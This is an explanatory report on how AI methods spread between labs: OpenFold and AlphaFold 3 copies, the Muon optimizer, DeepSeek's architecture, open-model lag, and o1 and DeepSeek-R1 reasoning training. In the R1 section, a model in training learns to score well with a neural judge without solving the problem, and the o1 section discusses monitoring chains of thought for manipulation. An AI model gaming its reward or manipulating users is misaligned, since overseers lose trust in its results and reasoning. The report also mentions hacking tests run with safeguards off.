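AlQuraishi helped to lead the OpenFold project, whose team wrote the missing training code and rebuilt the training data (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024, *OpenFold*). The experimental structures were public, but DeepMind had not released its alignments, which take a lot of computing power to produce, so the team made and published its own.

To imitate DeepMind's self-distillation, the OpenFold team needed predicted structures for about 270,000 more proteins. Training a first model to make them would have cost too much, according to *OpenProteinSet*, the project's account of its data, so the team generated them with AlphaFold 2's published weights. OpenFold is therefore partly distilled from the system it copies, and it only partly tests whether outsiders could have reproduced AlphaFold 2 without those weights.

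The copy, OpenFold, was about as accurate as AlphaFold 2. On nearly 200 recent proteins, OpenFold scored 0.911 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.913 on a measure of how well the predicted distances between neighbouring atoms match the real ones, where 1 is perfect. On 90 targets from the next CASP contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

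OpenFold was still training for much of that contest, which ran in the summer of 2022. So by withholding the training code and alignments, DeepMind kept others from retraining the system for about a year. That was twice as long as the gap between the talk and RoseTTAFold, even though OpenFold's developers had the full paper, working code and the weights. They were trying to make an exact copy, which takes longer than building something similar, and computing took up part of the year.

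Ahdritz and colleagues also learned things about the method from retraining that were not in DeepMind's paper. Full training took about 50,000 chip-hours, but the model reached about 90% of its final accuracy in the first 1,500. Researchers could therefore test a new idea with about 3% of the compute of a full run.

The method also needed surprisingly little data. A model trained on 10,000 protein chains, about 8% of the total, soon scored above 0.81, while the model trained on all the data peaked at 0.83. A model trained on only 1,000 chains reached 0.64, compared with a median of 0.62 at the 2018 contest for the first AlphaFold, which was trained on more than 100,000. These short runs missed some finer details, including rarer structural elements. Even so, they suggest that much of AlphaFold 2's advantage came from its design, which other labs can learn from a paper.

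### AlphaFold 3: a paper without code

AlphaFold 3 extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The paper included pseudocode, a readable outline of the algorithms that computers cannot run, but no code or weights. Researchers could use a free web server, with a daily limit, a restricted choice of small molecules and a ban on commercial use.

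Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter objecting that *Nature* had waived its usual expectation that authors share their code. The journal could have required the code, so it had some power over this route, but only to increase what was shared. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, and made the weights available to academics on request.

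Before DeepMind released the code, other groups had built their own versions of AlphaFold 3 from the paper. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August, less than four months after the paper, and reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's on proteins, nucleic acids and common small molecules. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September. The company reported that it placed 77% of the small molecules correctly in a standard test called PoseBusters, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also released a version, called Protenix.

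A group at MIT released Boltz-1 on 17 November, six days after DeepMind released its code. The group reported accuracy on a par with AlphaFold 3. Six days is far too short to build and train such a system, so the group must have done nearly all the work without DeepMind's code. It also published its training code and allowed commercial use, which DeepMind still did not.

The accuracy figures are less certain than the dates. Until November, outsiders could not freely run AlphaFold 3 on a test set of their choice, so they relied mainly on DeepMind's published scores. Chai-1's one-point lead on a single test shows that it was close to AlphaFold 3, not that it was better.

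In June 2025 the MIT group and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2, an open model that also estimates how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. The developers reported that it approached the accuracy of detailed physical simulations and ran about a thousand times faster. In October the OpenFold project released a preview of its own open copy of AlphaFold 3. In early 2026 ByteDance reported that a new version of its open model Protenix beat AlphaFold 3 on several tests, although the two were similar in size and used training data from the same period.

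### What each release was worth

| Date | What DeepMind released | What this gave outsiders | What it still withheld | First outside equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | AlphaFold 2's results and a talk | Existence proof and an outline of the design | Details, code, weights | RoseTTAFold, May 2021 (less accurate) | 5½ months |
| July 2021 | Paper, inference code, weights | The full method and the model itself | Training code, alignments | OpenFold, summer 2022 | About a year |
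| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 paper with pseudocode, limited web server | The method in outline and some use of the model | Code, weights | HelixFold3, August 2024 | Under 4 months |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 inference code, weights for academics | The model itself, for academic use | Training code, commercial use | Boltz-1, November 2024 | 6 days |

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code for six months, but was the only group with such a model for less than four of them. The shorter delay in 2024 suggests that each open release makes the next system harder to keep exclusive, since rivals have to reconstruct only what has changed. It doesn't prove that pseudocode is much more useful than a talk, because the groups that copied AlphaFold 3 could start from AlphaFold 2's code and from OpenFold.

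### Why language models may be different

The labs that copied AlphaFold 2 had the same data as DeepMind. Baek and Baker credit the success of both AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold to tens of thousands of protein structures that biologists had solved over 50 years and put in a public database. Language-model developers also use public text, but they add licensed, purchased and machine-generated data that a rival cannot download.

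Computing power was a smaller obstacle too. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores in about 11 days. OpenFold's 50,000 chip-hours would cost about $100,000 at $2 an hour. Because short runs gave most of the accuracy, a lab could also test guesses about the design inexpensively. With a large language model, some problems appear only at full scale, where each attempt costs millions of dollars.

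Groups copying AlphaFold could also measure how far behind they were, because CASP and CAMEO score every program's predictions against measured protein structures that the program cannot have seen. Language models have shared tests too, but the questions can leak into the training data, and no single score covers everything customers want from a model.

AlQuraishi was struck that DeepMind had succeeded more through careful software engineering than through sheer computing power, and he thought universities would find the engineering hardest to copy. DeepMind's rivals in language models, however, are companies with large engineering teams, so a talk as vague as the one in 2020 might help them more than it helped Baker's group.

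Even in biology, rivals may not always have the data. Baek and Baker warned that far fewer structures are known for proteins bound to drug-like molecules, and that many of these are not public. If a drug company with a large private collection published its whole method, including the training code, outsiders might still be unable to build as good a model.

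## The Muon optimizer and DeepSeek's open models

Muon is an optimizer, the rule that changes a model's weights after each batch of training examples. An individual researcher began by posting the training code online in October 2024, and by 2026 most of the leading open-weight labs were training with Muon. DeepMind, by contrast, released the finished AlphaFold 2 but kept the code that trained it.

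### How Muon works

A neural network stores most of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. After each batch, the training software calculates a gradient for every matrix. The gradient is a table of the same shape that shows how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly. AdamW, the standard optimizer, uses the gradients to adjust every weight separately, while Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

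It starts by keeping a momentum matrix M, a running total of the gradients G in which older ones gradually fade:

Mₜ = 0.95 × Mₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Any matrix can be split into separate directions, each with a strength, its singular value. In language models a few directions in M are usually far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update changes the model mainly along those few. Muon pushes all the singular values towards one, so that the weak directions count about as much as the strong ones. Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead uses the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, the operation that AI chips do fastest. It divides M by its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X, and then replaces X five times by

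3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This leaves the directions alone and applies one polynomial to each singular value s:

f(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Finally, Muon multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

A momentum matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values of 10 and 1, and its overall size (Frobenius norm) is √101, or about 10.05.

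| | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum matrix | 10 | 1 |
| After dividing by 10.05 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| Iteration 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| Iteration 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| Iteration 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| Iteration 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| Iteration 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

With a learning rate of 0.02, Muon changes both weights by about 0.014. Plain momentum would have changed the first weight ten times as much as the second. The values never settle at exactly one, because the coefficients are chosen for speed, but Muon's inventor found that errors of up to about 0.3 did no harm.

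### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Muon's inventor, Keller Jordan, tested it in NanoGPT speedrunning, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. Competitors publish their code. On 15 October 2024 Jordan switched from AdamW to Muon and trained the model 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. He wrote up the method that December.

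The basic idea was older than Muon. David Carlson and colleagues evened out updates in a similar way in 2015, as did Mark Tuddenham and colleagues in 2022, but Tuddenham's group reported that a well-tuned standard optimizer beat theirs. Jordan thought researchers had good reason to distrust papers on new optimizers, since many compared the new method with a badly tuned AdamW. The contest addressed this problem because anyone who could make AdamW work better could have put it back and taken the record. The next 12 records, by seven different researchers, all used Muon. Other labs therefore got working code and unusually good evidence that it was worth trying.

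Jordan had tested Muon on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it was not yet clear whether it would work on larger ones. Four months later, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi chatbot, answered the question in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers reported that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text, and they made two changes to restore it.

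One change was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, some weights grew so large that the chips' number format could no longer represent them precisely. The other change adjusted the size of Muon's updates for the shape of each matrix. Muon typically changes a weight by 1/√n, where n is the matrix's longer side, which is 0.1 when n is 100 but only 0.01 when n is 10,000. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √n, making the typical update 0.2 for every matrix. This is close to AdamW's, so a lab can keep the learning rate it has already tuned for AdamW.

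With these changes, Muon needed about 52% as much computing power as AdamW to reach the same loss. On RAND's trend, a secret saving of that size is worth about eight months. But the 52% figure comes from models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also fitted a slightly steeper curve for AdamW than for Muon, so if both curves are right, the saving shrinks as models grow.

Moonshot also trained two versions of a 16-billion-parameter model, Moonlight, which differed only in the optimizer. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version solved 37% of problems on a programming test, and the AdamW version solved 29%. On a broad knowledge test, they scored 60.4 and 60.2. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) later compared the optimizers on models of 30 and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and its results kept improving with larger batches while AdamW's did not. Larger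 batches let a lab spread the work over more chips and finish sooner.

Moonshot published its code for running Muon on many chips, and in July 2025 it released Kimi K2, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. While developing the model, Moonshot ran into a new problem with attention, the part of a transformer that compares a "query" from one token with a "key" from another to score how relevant they are to each other. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a trial run of a 53-billion-parameter model in which some of these scores passed 1,000. Scores that high can cause training to fail.

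Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts after each update. If a head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) has produced a score above 100, the software shrinks the weights that make its queries and keys. If the highest score was 400, for example, the software halves both sets of weights, which cuts the score to a quarter, or 100. Moonshot then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss.

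### Who could have kept Muon back

If Jordan had kept Muon to himself in October 2024, others might soon have found it anyway. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had recommended the Newton-Schulz iteration for a related optimizer in a paper that September, and Bernstein had been posting about a very similar method for months. Moonshot could also have withheld its two corrections to Muon, but Liu and colleagues note that others were adding weight decay and discussing how to scale the updates at about the same time.

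The corrections were still useful. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) cites a more recent model, Laguna M.1, whose developers first tried Muon without Moonshot's scaling. After about 450 billion tokens, the experts in its early layers began to fail one layer at a time, until training broke down. The developers also used a different form of weight decay, so the missing scaling may not have been the only cause.

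Open code did not remove all the engineering work either. Jordan had estimated that Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation needed to train a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Dion* (2025) objected that this assumes no chip repeats another's work. In Moonshot's published version, every chip in a group did the same calculation, and in Meta's setup such a group could contain 1,024 chips (8 × 128).

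Moonshot avoided the worst of this problem partly through luck, according to *Dion3* (2026). The software libraries of the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon, but later versions stopped doing so. K2 also consisted mostly of small matrices, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model among chips spread out Muon's work with little extra communication. A lab with a different design could copy the code and get a much slower training run. Developers have since found ways to avoid this slowdown. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, describes a version of Muon that assigns each matrix to a single chip. The model's developers also adopted QK-Clip.

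### Which labs use Muon in 2026

Hernanz listed the optimizers used in recent open mixture-of-experts models, based on their developers' reports. DeepSeek-V4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next all use Muon. Xiaomi switched most of MiMo-V2.6 to a variant of Muon partway through training. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses AdamW. Closed labs do not name their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has adopted Muon.

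DeepSeek's use of Muon is the easiest to trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits both Jordan and Moonshot, and DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's weight decay and its method of scaling updates. But its version runs ten iterations instead of five, and the last two use different coefficients (2, −1.5 and 0.5) that bring the singular values almost exactly to one. Applied to the 0.702 in the example above, they give 0.97 and then 1.00. DeepSeek did not need QK-Clip because its redesigned attention let it limit the scores directly.

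DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 18 months after Jordan's record. That gap is a poor measure of how long Muon took to reach the company, because a lab cannot easily change its optimizer halfway through a large training run and may wait for its next model.

Muon is much less useful to someone who only downloads models, because a lab has to pre-train its own model with Muon to get the benefit. Liu and colleagues used Muon to fine-tune a public Alibaba model that had probably been pre-trained with AdamW, and the result was slightly worse on all four tests than fine-tuning with AdamW.

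### DeepSeek-V3 and latent attention

Moonshot's Moonlight and K2 both use the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. Anyone could download V3's weights, a configuration file listing the size of every part, and code to run the model. In its report, DeepSeek explained the design and gave the training settings, the hardware and the computing time (about 2.8 million chip-hours).

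The most valuable part of the design was probably multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek had introduced with its previous model in May 2024. A language model generates one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating work, the software stores a key and a "value" (the information that a token contributes) for every earlier token, in every head of every layer. In a long conversation, this key-value cache can need more memory than the chips have.

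V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head's key and value are about 128 numbers long. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, a 100,000-token document would need about 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of one of the chips DeepSeek used.

Latent attention instead uses one matrix to compress each token's information into 512 numbers, from which other matrices can recover the keys and values for all 128 heads. Another 64 numbers record the token's position. The software stores 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, which is 57 times fewer, so the same document needs about 7 gigabytes. The software doesn't have to write out the full keys, because it can combine the recovery matrices with the model's other weights.

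The saving is smaller compared with the many models that already save memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a common arrangement with eight shared pairs of keys and values, where each key and each value has 128 numbers. This takes 2,048 numbers per token, about 3.6 times as many as latent attention uses.

Moonshot kept this attention method and changed several of the dimensions around it, as the K2 report shows:

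| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts active per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Moonshot had tested the changes. On an input of 128,000 tokens, using 128 attention heads instead of 64 would have required 83% more computation, and in smaller models doubling the heads reduced the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. Moonshot could focus its experiments on such questions because DeepSeek had already shown that the rest of the design worked at full size.

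The design also created the need for QK-Clip. A common way to stop attention scores from growing is to rescale every query and key to a standard size, but this requires the full keys, which latent attention avoids computing when the model is in use.

Other labs took a different part of V3, its method for balancing experts. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a small number that the software adds to the expert's score when choosing which experts to use. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overused experts and raises the bias of underused ones. According to Hernanz, most recent open models, including GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6, balance their experts this way.

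### What the open releases leave out

DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, but it did not list their sources or release complete training code. It put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, excluding its earlier research and experiments. A rival could therefore see which design DeepSeek had chosen, but not most of what the company had tried and rejected, or how much it had spent on that work.

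Moonshot's release had similar gaps. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2* page lists the model's weights, and code for parts of training, such as the optimizer, but not for the whole pipeline. The page has no link to the training data.

The missing experiments make some choices hard to copy with confidence. For example, labs disagree on whether to train the router with Muon too. DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to do so, while Alibaba and Xiaomi use AdamW. Only Alibaba gave reasons, and Hernanz found no model report with data comparing the two options.

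Hernanz, then a bachelor's student in Madrid, ran the comparison on two small models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. The results slightly favoured using Muon for the router. In these runs, Muon also left DeepSeek's balancing method with more imbalance to correct in the first mixture-of-experts layer, where early in training the busiest expert received four to seven times as many tokens as it would under an even split. The leading models are 50 to 2,000 times larger, so the results may not apply to them. Hernanz was able to study how two of the field's main training techniques interact because both were public.

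Weights may also reveal details that a developer leaves out of its report. Liu and colleagues found that over 90% of the weight matrices in their Muon-trained model had more evenly spread singular values than the same matrices in a matching model trained with AdamW. An outsider might be able to use this difference to guess which optimizer a lab had chosen, but usually wouldn't have a matching model for comparison.

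### How shared software spreads a method

Most labs build on the same free software, so once somebody adds a technique to it, other people hardly need to understand the technique to use it. PyTorch is the library in which most researchers write and train neural networks, and it now includes Muon. To try it, a developer changes roughly one line:

`torch.optim.Muon(matrices, lr=0.0002, adjust_lr_fn="match_rms_adamw")`

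The last setting enables Moonshot's scaling. If a developer leaves it out, PyTorch uses Jordan's original version, so it still helps to have read Moonshot's paper. The developer also needs a second optimizer, usually AdamW, for the parts of the network that Muon does not handle.

Hugging Face Transformers does the same for model designs. It contains code for hundreds of published architectures, and users can load DeepSeek-V3, including its latent attention, by giving the model's name. vLLM, another free program, runs such models efficiently for many users at once.

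Labs have a practical reason to copy a design that existing software already supports. Moonlight has the same architecture as V3, and users can easily deploy it with existing tools, according to its model card, reproduced on FriendliAI's *Moonlight 16B A3B* page. A lab with a new architecture has to write the software support itself or persuade others to do it.

Developers now do more of this work in advance. In July 2026, the week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Florian Brand recalled in *Open models recap*, a discussion with Lambert, that a year earlier companies had published the weights and left everyone else to work out how to run them. Now partners often get the weights early and have changes to vLLM ready days or weeks before the release.

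The largest models are still awkward to use. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Brand said just loading it takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Nathan Lambert thought people could need an extra month to adapt it and use it at scale.

### How far behind open models are

One way to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models is to count the months between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test, such as 50%, and an open one reaching it. Repeating this for many scores on 17 tests gives about 110 measurements. By this measure, open models in mid-2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Mozilla's figure of about four months is at the low end of this range, and so is DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 was three to six months behind on reasoning.

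The private tests are probably the better guide, because public questions can leak into training data and inflate scores. But private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the developer's own.

The gap also depends on the task. Brand judged K3 to be about as good at programming as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, though K3 missed some unusual cases. It did much worse at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting software flaws, ahead of the previous best open model at 24% but well behind the closed ones. K3 completed a long simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards,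 so ordinary customers could not have used all of that ability.

Another open model showed a similar pattern in November 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the model beat two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks but was clearly behind on advanced science. A developer can therefore make an open model look almost level with closed ones, or a year behind them, depending on which tests it chooses.

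People also disagree about whether the gap is growing. In the timed comparison, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and had grown since. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag as roughly constant. After K3 came out, Lambert said he had expected the gap to widen as training became more expensive, but that it seemed to be narrowing. All these comparisons cover only released models, not any that closed labs are keeping for internal use.

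None of these figures measures how fast techniques spread. An open lab can also close part of the gap by buying more chips or by training on a rival's outputs, as Anthropic has alleged several Chinese companies have done.

### Knowledge flows both ways

Closed labs can use everything that open labs publish, and they publish less themselves. Epoch AI makes this point in discussing whether labs with less computing power can catch up by copying. Labs with more computing power can copy too, and they have more chips on which to apply what they learn. If Muon saves two labs the same proportion of their computing, a lab that started with ten times as much computing power as the other keeps that advantage.

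Documented cases of a closed lab using a particular open technique are hard to find, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 provide one. Normally an attention head has to divide all its attention among the available tokens, even when none of them is relevant. Each head in the gpt-oss models has an extra learned number, called an "attention sink", that lets the head give almost no attention to any token. Academic researchers had published work on attention sinks before OpenAI used the idea. DeepSeek then used it in V4 and credited both the academics and OpenAI.

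An open release can also change what other companies publish. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

None of the inventors can take these techniques back. If Jordan deleted his code, Muon would still be in PyTorch and in the training systems of at least half a dozen companies. DeepSeek cannot recall V3's weights, and Moonshot's models use much of its design. A developer can put a stricter licence on its next model, as the Chinese company MiniMax has done, but it cannot withdraw the methods it has already published.

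## OpenAI's o1 and what its release told rivals

Unlike Keller Jordan, who gave away the code for Muon, OpenAI only sold access to o1, the first reasoning model. It withheld the weights, the training method and most of the text the model generated. Five rivals still released reasoning models within six months, and one of them, DeepSeek, published its method. The case gives a rough idea of how much a lab reveals just by selling a product.

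### How a reasoning model learns

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it writes, so if it has to answer a hard problem straight away, it can do very little calculation first. Writing out a chain of thought lets it do more calculation and build on its earlier steps.

By 2022 researchers knew that asking a model to work step by step improved its answers. Developers make a reasoning model by training it to do this well. They collect questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a numerical answer or programming tasks with tests, and the model makes several attempts at each. The program checks only the final answers, so nobody has to write out solutions or mark the steps. The training software adjusts the weights to make the chains of thought behind correct answers more likely. If checking a result or starting again tends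 to lead to correct answers, the model learns to do so more often.

### From Q* to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Rivals had some warning of o1. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had made progress on a project called Q*, which could solve school mathematics problems. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry and hoped the work would improve its models' reasoning. The project led to o1, and OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, that September.

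| Date | Model | Developer | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | – |
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 10 weeks |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 11 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 14 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 19 weeks |
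| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 weeks |

The rivals caught up first in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, o1-preview solved 45% of the problems. Alibaba's QwQ, with only 32 billion parameters, solved 50%, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2025). But on graduate-level science questions, QwQ scored 55% and o1-preview scored 73%.

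By January the rivals were close to the full version of o1. OpenAI had reported in September that this version solved 74% of the AIME problems, but did not release it until December. DeepSeek's R1 solved 80%. Moonshot's model solved 77.5%, according to *Scaling RL with LLMs*, a summary of Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Kimi k1.5*. DeepSeek also compared R1 with o1 on a wider set of 11 tests, and R1 won on 5, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, R1 scores 140, between o1-preview at 136 and the full o1 at 143. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.

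Counting from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's lead lasted between ten weeks and about four months, depending on the rival and the test. If Q* was the start of the same work, OpenAI had the technique in some form for at least a year before any of these rivals showed an equivalent.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it hid

OpenAI announced the model in a blog post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It disclosed:

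- **The general method.** A large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought, and the training was "highly data-efficient".
- **Two graphs.** One showed accuracy on AIME rising with the computing power used in training, and the other showed it rising with the computing power used to answer. Both rose steadily on a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the computing power.
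- **A few complete chains of thought.** They came from o1-preview, and showed it working through problems such as a cipher and a chemistry question.
- **Three learned habits.** The model corrected its mistakes, broke hard steps into easier ones, and changed its approach when one wasn't working.
- **Test scores.** These included a weak spot. People strongly preferred o1-preview to OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o for mathematics and programming, but not for some writing tasks.

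OpenAI did not reveal the algorithm, the reward, the training questions, the size of the model or the amounts of computing power behind the two graphs. It also hid the model's chains of thought from customers, who saw only a model-generated summary.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's chains of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and safety monitoring. It argued that a developer might one day read a model's chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating the user. This works only if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show customers reasoning without that training. Hiding the chains served both safety and business, as secrecy had with GPT-4, but this time OpenAI named competition as a reason for one specific decision.

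Three OpenAI researchers also went on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, where they discussed o1's chains of thought, its backtracking and its gains from extra computing power.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and in more detail in a *Nature* paper that September. The company started with the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning.

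DeepSeek used simple rules to reward the model. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the model got 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It also got a reward for putting its reasoning between two markers. DeepSeek chose not to have another neural network judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

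To turn rewards into changes in the weights, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model in training. The software samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates an advantage A for each, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group as a whole:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

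Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers divide 72 exactly. The correct answer is 12, and the model gives four answers:

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The software makes every token in the first chain of thought more likely and every token in the other three less likely. If three answers had been right and one wrong, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. So the method reinforces a correct answer more strongly when the model rarely finds it. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If all four answers use the markers,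 the reward for using them doesn't change the advantages, because it raises each answer's reward and the mean by the same amount.

The software multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the updated model's probability of giving the answer divided by the old model's. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the total as large as possible. In the example, making the correct answer 10% more likely raises its contribution from 1.73 to 1.90. Two measures keep the model from changing too quickly. Once the ratio passes a set limit, making a good answer even more likely adds nothing. The software also subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

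The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This takes a lot of computation, and the reward is hard to predict when the chain of thought is long, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning.

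DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the model answered each question many times and its most common answer was used. Its chains of thought grew longer even though length wasn't rewarded, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

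R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and it was poor at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on good answers. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but it scored 92 to R1-Zero's 54 on a test of open-ended requests. The extra stages mostly made the model more useful, while the simple reward had already produced nearly all of its ability in mathematics.

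The supplement also explains what failed, which customers could not have learned by querying o1. DeepSeek tried to reward individual steps, but it was hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. It tried a tree search like the one in DeepMind's Go program, but there were far too many possible continuations. When it tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, they became repetitive and didn't improve on AIME. The method worked only after DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion parameters or more.

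### How quickly others reproduced R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights with the preprint, but not the full training data. Four days later, on 24 January 2025, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues released TinyZero. They used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train a model of 3 billion parameters on puzzles in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the group put the cost at under $30. The same week, Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, began a public project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

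Matching DeepSeek's results took longer. Guo and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone brought an Alibaba model of 32 billion parameters to 47% on AIME. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried this with the same starting model and got only 30%. To reach 50%, the team had to make several changes to GRPO, including one to keep the model's answers varied. It published its version, DAPO, in March 2025, about eight weeks after R1.

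Outsiders reproduced R1's central effect in days and a serious mid-sized result in two months, while large companies took from ten weeks to more than five months to release a first answer to o1. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of publishing, because the reproductions were much smaller than R1 and companies also need time to turn a model into a product. Still, TinyZero's developers had a tiny fraction of Google's resources. Nathan Lambert wrote in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* that before R1 the field had only "potentially misleading blog posts" to go on. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all the reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might owe something to R1.

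### How large an advance it was

Epoch AI estimated how much extra computing power in pre-training would match the gain from reasoning training. Its researchers fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, which rise with the computing power used in pre-training. They used the curve to estimate how much an ordinary model would need to match o1, then divided this by their estimate for GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. The ratio was about nine on the graduate-level science test. A similar comparison of two Claude models gave a ratio between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about ten. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the cost of training the model.

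A tenfold gain equals a little over two years of the whole field's progress on RAND's eight-month halving trend. Muon and the Chinchilla rule each equaled a year or less. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training may have helped more than the transformer did, at least on these tests.

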